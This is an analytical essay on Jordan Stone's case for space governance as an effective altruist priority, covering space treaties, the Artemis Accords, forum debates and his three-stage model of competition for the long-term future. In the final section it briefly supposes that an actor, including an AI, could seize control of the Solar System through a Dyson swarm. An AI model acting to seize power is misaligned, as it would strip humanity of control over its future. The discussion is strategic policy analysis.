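# Jordan Stone's case for space governance as an effective altruist priority

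## Space law and effective altruist interest in it

Space governance is the set of treaties, national laws, norms and institutions that regulate what states and companies do in space. Most people who work on it deal with satellites, debris, weapons and, lately, mining rights on the Moon. A much smaller group is interested in its long-term effects. If people eventually live across the Solar System and around other stars, almost everyone who ever lives will live under the rules that take hold there, and some of those rules may come from decisions made this century.

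Jordan Stone belongs to the smaller group. He researched astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, as a PhD student at Imperial College London. He is now a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies how civilisation can get into a position to choose its long-term future well. His staff page, Forethought's *Jordan Stone*, describes his subject as the relationship between rapid AI progress, space governance and the long-term future. Since September 2023 he has posted as JordanStone on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to find where money and effort do the most good. His first essay there introduced space and existential risk (a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing humanity's long-term potential).

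### The Outer Space Treaty

Space is subject to several treaties, so calling it a legal free-for-all, as effective altruist writing sometimes does, is too strong. The United Nations (2002) collects five space treaties, and the oldest, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, covers a good deal. The Secure World Foundation (2025) counted 116 states as parties to it, including every major space power.

Article I lets all states explore and use space on an equal footing, with free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II bars states from appropriating the Moon, a planet or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or "by any other means". A state may therefore land where it likes and build a station, which it still owns under Article VIII, but it gains no title to the ground underneath.

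Article IV bars states from building military bases, holding manoeuvres or testing weapons of any type on the Moon and other celestial bodies. In orbit and in open space, it bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction.

Article VI deals with companies, and it matters more now than it did in 1967. It makes each state internationally responsible for what its companies do in space and requires the state to authorise and continually supervise them. The treaty therefore applies to private firms, but only through their own governments, so a firm whose government is lax is poorly supervised.

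Article IX obliges states to act "with due regard to the corresponding interests" of other states. A state that has reason to believe its plans would cause potentially harmful interference with another's activities must consult first, and a state that fears such interference may ask for consultation. The article does not require any state to stop its activities after consulting.

The treaty's text leaves three gaps, one of which is conventional anti-satellite weapons. Article IV does not ban them, although a reader commenting on Stone's *Space governance is not a cause area* (2025) said they had been "technically banned since 1966". A missile that carries an ordinary warhead from the ground to a satellite is not a weapon of mass destruction, and a satellite is not a celestial body. If the debris threatened another country's satellites, that country could invoke Article IX, but only to get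 a consultation. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist organisation that gives career advice, reports in its profile *Space governance* that China, India, Russia and the United States are all developing ways to disable satellites. Several governments have promised not to test anti-satellite missiles, but no binding agreement yet covers these weapons.

The Outer Space Treaty also lacks strong enforcement. It provides no court, standing inspectorate or penalties, though Article XII lets parties visit one another's stations on celestial bodies, reciprocally and with advance notice. Article XVI lets any party leave on a year's notice, so the treaty's durability depends on states finding it convenient to stay. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that a good treaty will produce lock-in, a state in which an institution, value or distribution of power becomes extremely hard to reverse.

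The gap that has caused the most argument concerns who owns what a miner digs up.

### Who owns extracted resources

Article II prevents a state from owning the Moon, but it is much less clear whether anyone may own a tonne of ice taken from it. Extraction can be read as a form of the "use" that Article I leaves free to everyone, or as appropriation by "other means". The treaty has no clause on extracted material that would settle the question.

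The Moon Agreement of 1979 was an attempt to settle the matter collectively. Despite its name, it covers every celestial body in the Solar System except the Earth. Under Article 11, the Moon and its resources are "the common heritage of mankind", and no state, company or person can own the surface, the subsurface or resources "in place". The parties undertake to set up an international regime to govern exploitation when it is about to become feasible. That regime must share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for those that contributed to exploration. Article 4 also provides for due regard to the interests of future generations, which is unusually longtermist for a treaty (longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority).

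Only 17 of the 95 members of the UN's space committee had ratified the Moon Agreement by April 2020, according to a U.S. executive order issued that month and reprinted in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* title. The order declared that the United States does not view space as a global commons, and instructed the Secretary of State to object whenever anyone treats the Agreement as customary international law.

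The United States had already passed a law on the question in November 2015. It allows an American citizen who recovers a space resource commercially to possess, own, transport, use and sell it, provided the citizen obtained it in accordance with applicable law, including the country's international obligations. The law's limits are a bit unclear. An essay in The Space Review points out that Congress defined a space resource as any "abiotic resource in situ in outer space", which taken literally includes land. But the law grants rights only to a resource "obtained", and it is hard to see how anyone could obtain land that stays where it is without doing what Article II forbids. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have since passed their own space resource laws, as 80,000 Hours notes.

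The American reading then spread through NASA's *The Artemis Accords* (2020), a set of principles that eight countries, including the United States, signed at the outset. The Accords are a "political commitment", not a treaty. They apply to the civil activities of the signatories' space agencies on the Moon, Mars, comets and asteroids, in orbit around the Moon or Mars, at the Earth–Moon Lagrangian points (places where a spacecraft can hold its position with little fuel) and in transit between these places. The book chapter *The Artemis Accords and International Space Law* points out that they do not cover other bodies or orbits.

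The signatories affirm in Section 10 that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". Section 11 introduces safety zones, which are areas where an operation such as a drilling site could reasonably cause harmful interference, either in normal running or through an accident. The signatory starting the operation determines the zone and notifies the other signatories and the UN Secretary-General. The other signatories commit to give notice and coordinate before they operate inside it. The zone must match the operation in size and scope, and it ends when the operation does.

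Before Denmark joined the Accords, the Danish research institute DIIS reported that critics had called this a thinly veiled way to legitimise corporate appropriation of territory and bypass the UN. On paper, the charge goes too far, because a safety zone confers no title and no right to exclude others, and signatories commit to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies. But the Accords set no time limit, so a mine that runs for fifty years keeps its zone for fifty years. If it sits on the best ice deposit in the region, that may differ little from ownership in practice.

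Membership of the Accords has grown quickly. *NASA Celebrates as Artemis Accords Surpasses 75 Signatories* (Dooren, 2026) announced in September that Albania, Croatia, Côte d'Ivoire and San Marino had joined, and Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026, according to *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory* (Shaw, 2026). The count may overstate support for Article II, because a country has to accept the Accords to take part in NASA's lunar programme, and many governments want to take part whatever they think of that article. China and Russia have not signed. Russian officials consider the Accords too centred on the United States, according to Space Odyssey Hub's *Artemis Accords Explained*, and the two countries are building their own lunar programme with a rival framework.

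The UN looks unlikely to bring the two camps together soon. Its space law body still had a working group on the legal aspects of space resources scheduled for April 2026 (UNOOSA, *Legal Subcommittee*, 2026). At that session, the American delegation called the current legal framework effective and saw no need for further binding agreements on fundamental issues (United Nations, *Outer Space* transcript).

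### Effective altruists take up the subject

The EA Forum's *Space governance* page lists 36 posts up to March 2025. The oldest, Tobias Baumann's *Space governance is important, tractable and neglected* from 7 January 2020, argues for the claim in its title. Effective altruists usually compare problems by their importance (how much is at stake), tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how little work others already do).

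Baumann argues that space governance is important mainly because space is so large. The Milky Way alone has at least 100 billion planets, and what happens on them could range from cooperation that nearly everyone would welcome to warfare on a cosmic scale. Such warfare would be a suffering risk, or s-risk, which is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Large settlements are far off, but he thinks distance is a reason to work on governance now. The nearest star is 4.3 light years away, so a message and its reply take 8.6 years, which is too slow for any police force to work. He suggests that if agreements can be enforced at all, the means of enforcement may have to be part of each colony from the start, so they would have to be agreed before anyone leaves.

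Baumann was less sure about tractability. The spacefaring powers have competing interests and had not agreed on much for decades. He hoped they compete mainly over short-term matters, which would leave the long-term ones open to a small number of people with good proposals, but he acknowledged that governments with no stake in a question may not want to discuss it. One reader replied by citing the history of the United States, where settlers kept treaties with native peoples until they wanted the land badly enough to find excuses to break them. Baumann did not endorse a particular regime, but he argued against dividing space into territories whose owners do as they please, since nobody could then stop an atrocity inside one. He suggested alternatives such as property rights subject to a veto, or licences to use particular resources in particular ways.

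Fin Moorhouse made the fuller case in a profile for 80,000 Hours, first published on 14 February 2022 and updated since. He describes two ways early rules could last. In the slow one, settlements grow over a century or more and their founding documents shape them, much as the American constitution has survived a more than hundredfold growth in population. In the fast one, people launch self-replicating probes that settle a large part of the reachable universe from blueprints sent with them, and the values and governance in those blueprints could stay locked in for an extraordinarily long time. He concludes that humanity should keep its options open and make time for reflection before it starts anything irreversible. Other writers call this the long reflection, a proposed period of careful moral inquiry before choices such as settling other stars. Moorhouse also argues that, in the nearer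 term, arms control in orbit could make a war between great powers less likely, because armies rely on satellites to warn them of missile launches and a country that suddenly loses its satellites may assume it is under attack.

The constitutional comparison seems weak for the law as it stands, because the Outer Space Treaty, unlike the American constitution, came without a government or courts to apply it. Moorhouse also suggests that states might agree more easily on remote questions than on pressing ones, because they discount the far future and so can be generous about it, though he allows that this may not hold in practice. The Moon Agreement is a discouraging precedent. Lunar mining was a very remote prospect in 1979, yet the biggest space powers still declined to bind themselves.

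Moorhouse sets out the main objections himself. Stronger political forces may later override anything agreed today. Acting early may lock in worse rules than people would write later. And transformative AI will probably arrive before large settlements do, change the political order, and make earlier work on space governance obsolete. He conceded much of this last point to a critic in 2022, saying that probably not much of the preparatory work would survive such AI, and that he was significantly less excited about long-term space governance than about AI alignment and AI governance. He still put the chance of space governance work making a difference above zero.

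80,000 Hours now rates space governance "Sometimes recommended", after rating it a "potential highest priority area" in 2022. The organisation may have changed its labels rather than lowered its rating, but it explains the current one by saying that it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities in space governance than in its top priorities. It estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, fewer than five of whom research it from a longtermist perspective.

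Two organisations grew out of the interest in space governance in 2022. In July, Bartu Kaleagasi and Gustavs Zilgalvis launched the Center for Space Governance, a non-profit meant to map the field and build on Moorhouse's profile. They wrote that several of its team came from a space community that Moorhouse had brought together that year. In September, Carson Ezell's *Announcing the Space Futures Initiative* (2022) introduced a group that he directed with Madeleine Chang and Olaf Willner. It planned a research agenda, discussion groups at Harvard and MIT, and support for academic projects. The first commenter on the post doubted that space governance could become truly important before artificial general intelligence arrived. The reply was that concrete regulations might well not matter much before then, but that the values of the leading space actors mattered more, as did the chance to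 try out forms of governance in space that AI might later need.

Interest then declined. In a February 2025 post mainly about what kind of cause space governance is, Stone described it as "briefly trendy" and now rarer. He partly blamed the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose money had supported projects including the Space Futures Initiative. As far as he could tell, many of the people involved had moved to AI safety or s-risks.

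This was his impression, and he gave no funding figures, but the EA Forum list is consistent with it. The list has 14 posts from 2022 (including an apparent April Fools' post announcing a conference on Mars), seven from 2023 and six from 2024. Stone wrote four of the 13 posts from 2023 and 2024. The dates can't show how much of the drop was due to the loss of FTX money. Moorhouse's profile and both launches came in 2022, so that year would stand out anyway, and AI safety would have drawn people away from the field even if the money had remained.

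Forethought has since taken up the subject, and Moorhouse has published on it there too. In a later Forum comment, Stone estimated that about 10 to 15 longtermists were working on space governance, or roughly three full-time equivalents. He and Chase Hamilton have begun to spin a separate organisation out of Forethought, aimed at the space policy community. Its planned subjects include data centres in orbit, military activity beyond Earth orbit, extreme concentration of power, and viatopia, the philosopher Will MacAskill's term for a state of society well placed to reach a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be.

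## Why Stone treats space governance as support for other causes

In his post of 24 February 2025, *Space governance is not a cause area*, Stone considers where the subject belongs among the things effective altruists work on. He thinks the answer affects how people in the field should spend their time. He published the post during Draft Amnesty Week, when Forum users share drafts that they would otherwise never publish. He warned readers that the ideas were unrefined, that he kept changing his mind and that his conclusions contradicted one another. The conclusions do conflict, so the post does not represent a settled position.

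### What kind of work it is

Effective altruists use "cause area" for a cluster of problems or opportunities that they treat as one field when deciding where to put money and effort. Stone realised that he didn't know what he meant by the term. People treat s-risks as a single cause area, even though they range from AI-backed authoritarianism to new biospheres full of suffering animals. But they split existential risks into AI safety, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He settles on defining a cause area as a group of people who have specialised to collaborate on "a cluster of opportunities to do good". This explains the different treatment fairly well, since everyone who works on s-risks needs similar methods for thinking about speculative futures, while a virologist and an arms control negotiator have less to teach each other.

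He then sorts cause areas by how they approach a problem. Some tackle problems directly, whether present ones, as in global health and animal welfare, or future ones, as in work on AI safety and engineered pandemics. Others, such as effective altruist community building and helping decision-makers reason better, work indirectly. These are usually called meta-cause areas, meaning they do good mainly by supporting work on other causes. Stone thinks people had wrongly grouped space governance with AI safety and pandemics, and that it belongs with community building.

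Stone's reason draws on the philosopher Toby Ord's distinction between a risk and a risk factor, which is something that makes other risks worse. In his view, space is a risk factor for war and astronomical suffering, so governing it is part of the solution to those problems rather than a separate problem. He compares space governance most closely to international policy, a skill that someone can apply to pandemics, AI or war. He adds that nobody can sensibly score a skill for importance, tractability and neglectedness, but elsewhere in the same post he rates space governance on those same criteria, calling it "still important, tractable, and neglected".

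Stone is also inconsistent about whether space governance is a cause area. In the title he denies that it is one, in the opening summary he calls it a cause area that supports other causes, and in the closing paragraph he prefers "speciality area". He asks why human resources isn't a cause area if a cause area is only a set of skills. David Manheim commented that the title summarised the post's view very poorly, and Stone agreed. His best guess by then was that space governance is like international policy, but that effective altruists should treat it more like community building.

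The first cause Stone lists is great power conflict. Space is already a domain of warfare, and the dispute over the Artemis Accords' safety zones could extend the rivalry to the Moon. He considers the link to s-risks obvious because the size of space enables or worsens almost all of them. The existential risks he names are natural threats from space, space weapons and altered asteroid orbits. He thinks animals taken to space will probably suffer a lot, a problem he calls neglected but probably not important yet. For global health, he worries that inequality will grow if countries without space programmes have no part in space activity, and he mentions satellites that track disasters and help farmers. He includes climate change because satellites monitor it. He also thinks space professionals may be best placed to advocate for longtermism. He wants effective altruists to have their own views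 on settling space rather than let Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, control the narrative.

Several of these cases have little to do with governance. A satellite that measures crops helps farmers whether or not anyone improves a treaty. Excluding the cases where the benefit comes from the technology itself leaves war between great powers, existential risk, s-risks and some of the inequality cases. These are much narrower than most of what effective altruists do, but they include some of the largest problems effective altruists care about.

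For Stone, treating space governance as support for other causes means changing how people work on it. He borrows a breakdown of community building as 40% field building, 35% network development, 20% movement support and 5% getting organisations to adopt new practices. He concludes that people in space governance should concentrate on networks, as he says the UN does, and probably on building the field. This seems a bit hasty, because helping politicians reason better is also indirect work and nothing suggests that the same percentages would suit it. The advice also matches what he was already inclined to do. In *JordanStone's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts he began in 2023, he suggested a seminar series on space and existential risk that November, and in January 2024 he listed seven possible projects, including a careers event and webinars to build a community in the space sector.

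A bigger difficulty appears in a note near the top of the February post, where Stone concedes that much of his argument also applies to AI safety, since AI will affect every other cause. He says AI differs because it is an existential risk in itself, with a clear outcome to avoid. Whether space governance counts as support for other causes therefore depends on whether it has disasters of its own to prevent, and a day later Stone argued that it does.

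### The near-term problems

Stone was replying to a commenter called David T, who agreed with the post and wanted to go further. David T wrote that he was one of the few people likely to direct commercial research grants towards anything resembling space governance in the next couple of years, but still considered it mostly a background matter on which people with real solutions should consult a specialist. Stone answered with a list of things that could go very badly by the 2030s.

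The most serious risk is probably at the Moon's south pole, where the United States and the China–Russia partnership both want a base but disagree about how anyone may claim a site. Stone sees a high potential for conflict there, which would set a terrible precedent. He also thinks mining companies have a high chance of accidentally changing the orbits of several asteroids, which could leave little warning of an impact or scatter fragments among satellites. He knows of no policy against this. The Outer Space Treaty's general duties would still apply to such a company through its government, but none specifically covers moving an asteroid.

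Stone worries about debris around both the Earth and the Moon. Around the Earth, a few more anti-satellite tests or a bad meteoroid shower might set off Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which wreckage from each collision causes more collisions. There is less room around the Moon, and no atmosphere to burn up old satellites. Operators there are already dodging one another's spacecraft, and NASA and the European Space Agency want to add communication networks.

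The last item is the first human footprints on the Moon. Stone expects dust plumes from mining to destroy them in the 2030s. He thinks they could become the greatest cultural heritage a spacefaring civilisation has, and that a small box over some of them would save 90% of the value. The figure is clearly a guess, but the box would be cheap. The Artemis Accords include a commitment to preserve historic landing sites, but China and Russia have not signed them.

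David T accepted that these were valid concerns, but thought poor tractability was a bigger problem for the field than neglect. He argued that everyone in the space business already knows anti-satellite weapons are a terrible idea, and that tests happen anyway because states fail to coordinate and nobody can enforce the rules. Stone had asked whether Musk would de-orbit the thousands of satellites in SpaceX's Starlink network. David T replied that SpaceX's licence from the American communications regulator already requires this, and that SpaceX has every reason to protect low orbit because it makes more money there than anyone else. He added that if Musk one day guts the regulator and ignores the obligation, it won't be because of a lack of policy papers.

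This is a good objection to most of the debris problem, but his main example doesn't support it. His remark that a ban has existed since 1966 presumably refers to the Outer Space Treaty, whose text the UN General Assembly approved that December, but the treaty doesn't cover conventional anti-satellite missiles. The states that tested them broke no ban, so the tests are better evidence that space powers haven't agreed on a rule than that they ignore the rules they accept. People in space governance are supposed to draft a rule these powers could accept, though David T's pessimism about whether a handful of effective altruists can help much with that seems reasonable.

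David T also argued that the way to deal with Kessler syndrome is to develop ways to prevent and clear debris, since regulators are already well aware of the threat. The engineering does matter more, but a dead satellite still belongs to its owner, so a company needs permission to remove another country's wreckage. And the question at the top of his own list, how large numbers of satellites affect the upper atmosphere when they burn up, needs study.

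Manheim agreed that space governance isn't the highest-impact area, but he thought there were many possible futures in which giving it a small percentage of effective altruist attention would do a great deal of good. Because it complements other work, it could well belong in the best overall portfolio of causes. David T answered that he had never said nobody should study it. He objected to 80,000 Hours ranking it above global health, and Manheim agreed with him about that. The portfolio argument is hard to assess without numbers, and people could make it for many neglected subjects. It does at least suit a field this small, where a few more people would be a large proportional increase but a tiny share of the movement's effort.

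### Whether advanced AI makes the work pointless

On 1 December 2025, Yarrow Bouchard made a sharper version of the objection that Moorhouse partly conceded in 2022. Bouchard was commenting on *The Next Decades Will Plausibly Be Completely Insane* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025), which summarises Forethought's case for preparing for an explosion in AI-driven research. Bouchard doubts that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near, but argued that space governance makes little sense even for people who think it is, and that Forethought might as well have chosen drought-resistant crops. Suppose AGI arrives in ten years and then compresses a century of progress into each decade. Ten years of work on space governance before AGI would take one year afterwards, so waiting means finishing in year 11 instead of year 10. If people couldn't trust the AI to help, Bouchard argued, that would be a safety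 problem or a shortfall in its abilities, and they should work on that directly.

Stone replied the same day, disclosing that he had applied to work at Forethought. He conceded that early work is plausibly not very important if AI ends in catastrophe or in something close to utopia, and then set out four scenarios in between:

- Technology advances quickly without AGI, through better algorithms and semi-autonomous robots.
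- AGI arrives unevenly, in the hands of several companies, without being catastrophically misaligned.
- AGI serves the aims of some person or group but not those of the world at large.
- Several actors control AGIs with competing goals.

Stone argued that AI could speed up industry without settling how to govern it. Leaders might distrust a superintelligence's advice, or the law might keep AI out of government. An AI might also be able to run self-replicating factories but not be wise enough to write a constitution.

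Stone's second argument is that some things will stay locked in even if AI reshapes governance. One is the distribution of resources, meaning who has physical access to asteroids, fuel depots, the lunar poles and launch capacity. Another is institutions, since governments with AGI will inherit whatever means of coordination exist when it arrives. The last is military positions, such as autonomous interceptors and sensors at Lagrangian points, which may become entrenched.

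Some of these depend on timing much more than others. Nobody can hold the best lunar ice when AGI arrives unless they reach it beforehand, and nobody is mining the Moon or an asteroid yet. Stone says the disagreement may come down to whether space industry has created lasting imbalances by then, and that his case is stronger if the explosion in AI capabilities comes closer to 2060 than 2030. Launch capacity is an exception because it already exists and is unevenly distributed. Forethought released a discussion between Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson about why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the United States could then lock out its rivals. But a lead in rockets alone might not last long if those rivals have AI that can design and build rockets.

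Military lock-in requires hardware in space before AGI, but no mines or factories. A government can pay for the hardware, and the United States already plans space-based interceptors for its Golden Dome missile defence system. Institutional lock-in doesn't need space industry, and the treaties and the UN committee already exist. But it is also the easiest of the three to undo, since a state can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. Bouchard's advice to wait is therefore strongest for institutional lock-in, the part of Stone's argument that short AI timelines weaken least.

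Bouchard was not persuaded, arguing that if AGI freezes the arrangements in space, it will presumably also freeze authoritarian governments, class disparities and the position of every dominant company on Earth. Bouchard considers that outcome horrible but thinks the sensible response is to do something about AGI, since nobody can perfect the world in ten years. Stone therefore needs to explain why space deserves separate attention. Working on one lock-in can still be useful when there are many, particularly if that one is larger or harder to reverse. Stone thinks this is true of space, because a group that already controlled industry on the Moon or among the asteroids could use rapid technological progress to take control of the long-term future. This claim is part of his three-stage model of competition, but he has since written in a reply on his Forum page that he is open to the possibility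 that the contest in space doesn't matter very much.

They also disagreed about whether space might help to produce advanced AI. Stone suggested that superintelligence might need so much energy that companies would expand into space to get it, citing Google's Project Suncatcher, which aims to run machine learning on satellites. Bouchard calculated that even at an optimistic launch price of $200 per kilogram, launching an ordinary solar panel would cost about $4,000, or 10 to 30 times the retail price of a rooftop one. A panel in the right orbit collects several times as much energy, but not enough to make up the difference. The question was still open in May 2026, when Parrack and Moorhouse (2026) examined launch costs, cooling and chip failures in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* If such data centres are built, space industry will grow alongside AI, and it will matter less which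 arrives first.

### Building the field

In an undated comment, probably written around the turn of 2026, Stone estimated that longtermist space governance amounts to about three full-time people. He was about 90% sure that he knew everyone in the field. 80,000 Hours estimates perhaps one full-time equivalent, but it counts only researchers and may have counted earlier. Stone said that most newcomers entered the field informally, by contacting Moorhouse, who introduced them to the others.

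On 13 September 2026, Stone announced an organisation he is setting up with Chase Hamilton. Hamilton is a Washington attorney who previously advised technology companies on space law and export controls, according to Forethought's *Chase Hamilton*. They plan to build up the existing field of space policy so that it deals better with longtermist issues. Their research agenda also includes using AI to combine space surveillance data.

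In replies below the announcement, Stone explained why this needed a separate organisation. Forethought writes mainly for effective altruists and people in frontier AI, while the new group would write for space lawyers and officials, who know space well but are new to AI. These readers would also need more persuading that people who may one day live in space matter now. He expected to publish policy proposals and forecasts of how AI will affect space activity, and possibly to start a fellowship. Forethought had just finished a six-month research sprint on space governance, and he expected it to do less on the subject as the new group took over.

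The organisation's plan is close to the networks and field building Stone recommended in February 2025, but it would serve far fewer causes. The announced agenda leaves out animal welfare, global health and climate change, and most of it involves AI. The plan to work with companies and governments also partly answers David T's complaint that the field lacks coordination more than study, although a good relationship with officials falls far short of an agreement between the US and China. When Stone announced the organisation, it had no public name, and he and Hamilton were still looking for people to help set it up.

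## The risk that one actor takes control of the Solar System

Stone posted *3 Stages of Competition for the Long-Term Future* on 30 November 2025, the day before his exchange with Bouchard. In it, he asks when humanity's long-term path will be settled and argues that a single actor, whether a state, a company, a small group or an AI, could take control of it in any of three stages. In stage one, an actor could take control of the Earth, either with the most powerful superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) or by mastering machines that build copies of themselves. If nobody does, actors compete in stage two for the Sun's energy, which one of them could capture with a Dyson swarm, a very large number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. If several actors end up sharing the Sun, they compete for the galaxy in stage three.

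Stone guesses that the long-term future is about 70% determined on Earth and about 30% determined around the Sun, with a negligible share determined in the rest of the galaxy. He was confident in the overall message but expected to refine the ideas a lot. On this view, space governance matters mostly if events on Earth haven't already settled the long-term future. It matters little if humanity is extinct, if an AI or a small group rules the world, or if everyone follows the advice of a benevolent superintelligence. Stone says it might still matter if Earth's ruler is open to advice about what to do with the rest of the universe.

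Stone gives the galaxy so little weight because of energy. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every reachable galaxy. Whoever controls that energy can reach other stars quickly and, Stone argues, stop anyone else from leaving the Solar System. An actor who set off first without harnessing the Sun's energy would probably depend on rockets, which he thinks would struggle to reach even the nearest star system in much less than 100 years. He later wrote that this may be a minority view, since MacAskill and Moorhouse imply in their work for Forethought that races to other stars are important.

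### Why prevent a power grab

Stone doesn't find it useful to plan for the best possible galactic civilisation, because people would first have to work out what consciousness is and settle on a theory of morality, among other things. He puts the chance of humanity completing all the hard steps at 10–30%, mostly in futures where a well-aligned superintelligence speeds through the long reflection. He considers preventing power grabs much more tractable, because almost any moral goal is easier to pursue if a rogue actor hasn't taken over, and nobody has to choose humanity's final values first. He also thinks this answers the common objection that the effects of today's space policy will fade over time. A power grab in space could come within 10 to 30 years, so a policy needn't last for billions of years to make a difference.

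This is a good reply about timescales, but it understates how much work would remain. The Sun will still be there after the first attempt fails, so people will have to keep preventing later ones. Stone also thinks it would be a disaster if the competition continued beyond the Solar System, and he accepts in a footnote that some person, coalition or AI will take control eventually. He wants that to happen through a thoughtful global process. Preventing a power grab would therefore give people time to reach a worldwide agreement, but they would still need to reach one.

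### How a head start grows

A Dyson swarm's collectors could power the mining and manufacturing that produce more collectors, which would in turn supply more power. Stone thinks construction could start between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. He thinks a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, which would put completion between 2055 and 2120. These dates are loose, since he also writes in the same post that the contest over the Sun could begin in the next 5 to 20 years, or as early as 2030.

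Stone's picture of the growth comes from Armstrong and Sandberg, who wanted to show that spreading between galaxies is fairly easy for an advanced civilisation, which makes it more puzzling that nobody has seen any aliens. They weren't forecasting a race. Their model takes Mercury apart to build solar collectors, starting with one square kilometre of panels. It assumes that collectors turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, that a tenth of this power goes into lifting material off the planet, and that turning the material into working collectors takes five years. Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of it removed in the last four years. The final batch then needs five years of processing, which gives the total of about 36 years that Stone cites.

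The finished swarm in this model has an area of about 42 quadrillion square kilometres, so the first square kilometre has to double about 55 times, or once every seven or eight months on average. This supports Stone's claim that a swarm that is 0.1% complete is at least 80% of the way through its construction time, because growing from 0.1% to 100% takes only ten more doublings. But he was wrong to tell a commenter that the five-year processing time is "essentially the doubling time". At one doubling every five years, the swarm would take about 275 years. The model is much faster because each array powers the mining of enough material for hundreds of times its own area before the first new collectors are ready.

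Stone calculates that after four years of this feedback, a first mover's collector area would be about 80 times its starting size, and after five years about 150 times. A rival who started four years late would need an initial investment 80 times as large to catch up. If the first mover had spent $500 million, the rival would have to spend $40 billion, and Stone thinks building and launching that much hardware could take so long that catching up might be impossible. In a separate comparison, he finds that a small head start leaves the first mover with about five times as much energy as the rival after 36 years. He says the first mover could use that energy to destroy the rival, though it's unclear exactly how.

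Growth alone doesn't produce permanent control. Suppose both swarms grow exponentially at the same rate *g*, and one starts *L* years earlier. The leader's swarm is then *e*^(*gL*) times as large as the follower's. The gap widens in absolute terms, but the ratio stays the same. Once the leader runs out of sunlight or material, the follower can keep growing and close the gap. To stay in control, the leader has to use its advantage before then, by attacking the follower or taking the resources the follower needs. The argument for permanent control depends on this step, which seems much less certain than the growth.

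A big AI company could also find the $40 billion. Parrack and Moorhouse estimate that one gigawatt of data centres on Earth costs about $37–43 billion over five years, including chips. Factories and rockets would be a tighter constraint than money. Stone's multiplier seems to assume that a dollar buys the same area of collectors four years later. During very fast technological progress, it would probably buy much more, particularly if the rival could copy the leader's designs. The rival would also have to miss or ignore what was happening for four years. Stone is only about 20% sure that anyone could disguise the early stages, and even then not for long.

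Stone gives another reason to doubt that several actors would share the Sun: collectors closer in can shade those further out. This could set off a race towards the Sun until the collectors overheat or melt. Shading makes sharing less stable, but it doesn't obviously help whoever starts first. A swarm closer to the Sun needs less area to catch the same light, so a latecomer with a more heat-resistant design could shade the leader's collectors.

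Stone writes that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than "Earth", but the right number depends on what "Earth" means. The Sun emits 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so 0.1% of its output is 3.8 × 10^23 watts. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* puts human power use in 2019 at 18.35 terawatts. The sunlight caught would be about 20 billion times that, and the power generated would be about 7 billion times that if collectors convert a third of the sunlight, as Armstrong and Sandberg assume. Stone's figure matches a conversion rate of only about 3%. If "Earth" instead means all the sunlight that falls on the planet, the ratio is only about two million before any losses, and Stone's figure is far too high. Any of these amounts of power would be decisive, so correcting the figure does not undermine Stone's argument.

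### Doubts about the contest in space

A commenter asked where Stone's confidence in 20 to 60 years came from. He conceded that the range "comes out of nowhere" in the post. He based it mostly on his own reworking of Armstrong and Sandberg's model, which uses asteroids instead of Mercury and accounts for refining the materials. He hadn't published this work, partly because it was unfinished and partly because he worried that it could be hazardous to argue that swarms are easier to build than people think. He had also talked to specialists, including Sandberg, but didn't know whether they would endorse the range. He asked readers to treat it as the subjective opinion of someone who had spent a decent amount of time on the subject.

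The commenter suspected that the range was too slow. An industry of a billion kilograms would have to grow by 14 orders of magnitude to match Mercury's mass, which would take about four years if it doubled every month. Stone agreed that making a collector might take only days or weeks, and suggested that some rare material could become the bottleneck. Given that reply, it is hard to see why construction should "definitely" take longer than 20 years. Other estimates are far slower. *Review and viability of a Dyson Swarm* finds that a swarm based around Mars could match the world's 2019 power consumption within fifty years. That is about one part in 20 trillion of the Sun's output. The dates deserve little confidence when published estimates for similar periods differ by a factor of trillions.

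The same commenter's deeper objection was that no serious rival would start late. Technology that lets industry replicate itself in space should also let it do so on Earth, and everyone who has it will be racing to grow. Waiting a year would be like the United States deciding not to grow its economy for a century. Stone replied that a weaker power might change its strategy rather than its timing, giving up the race on Earth to put its resources into space. He thought this could work if the country already had mines and factories in space, if its rivals were fighting for survival, if it made an investment so large that others wouldn't consider it, or if it built up slowly and stealthily.

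These conditions are possible, but they narrow the scenario. The rivals must have similar technology and still fail to copy a strategy that wins control of the Sun. Stone also conceded that raw energy might not be enough. He wrote that if he had a Dyson swarm and ordinary AGI, he would be scared of a superintelligence on Earth, though not of Earth's economic might.

Another commenter pointed out that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist, and that the people developing parts of it work separately and have little funding. Closing the gap quickly would take a joint research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be conspicuous. The difficulty of sending power and data between planets, and the constant damage from radiation, also make permanent dominance by one actor less likely. This is a strong objection to a secret project in the near future. It is weaker if AI has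 already automated research and robotics, as Stone's timeline mostly assumes.

Orbital data centres are the closest thing to a first step towards the feedback loop Stone worries about. Parrack and Moorhouse concluded in May 2026 that, without transformative AI, these probably won't hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but that they could plausibly account for much of the computing capacity companies build during the 2030s. The forecast for the 2030s depends on SpaceX's Starship cutting launch costs from about $1,500 per kilogram to around $100. So Stone may well be right that companies will be putting large solar arrays in space by 2035. But these satellites would orbit the Earth and come from factories on the ground, so their numbers would grow only as fast as companies could build and launch them. The feedback loop needs mines and factories in space.

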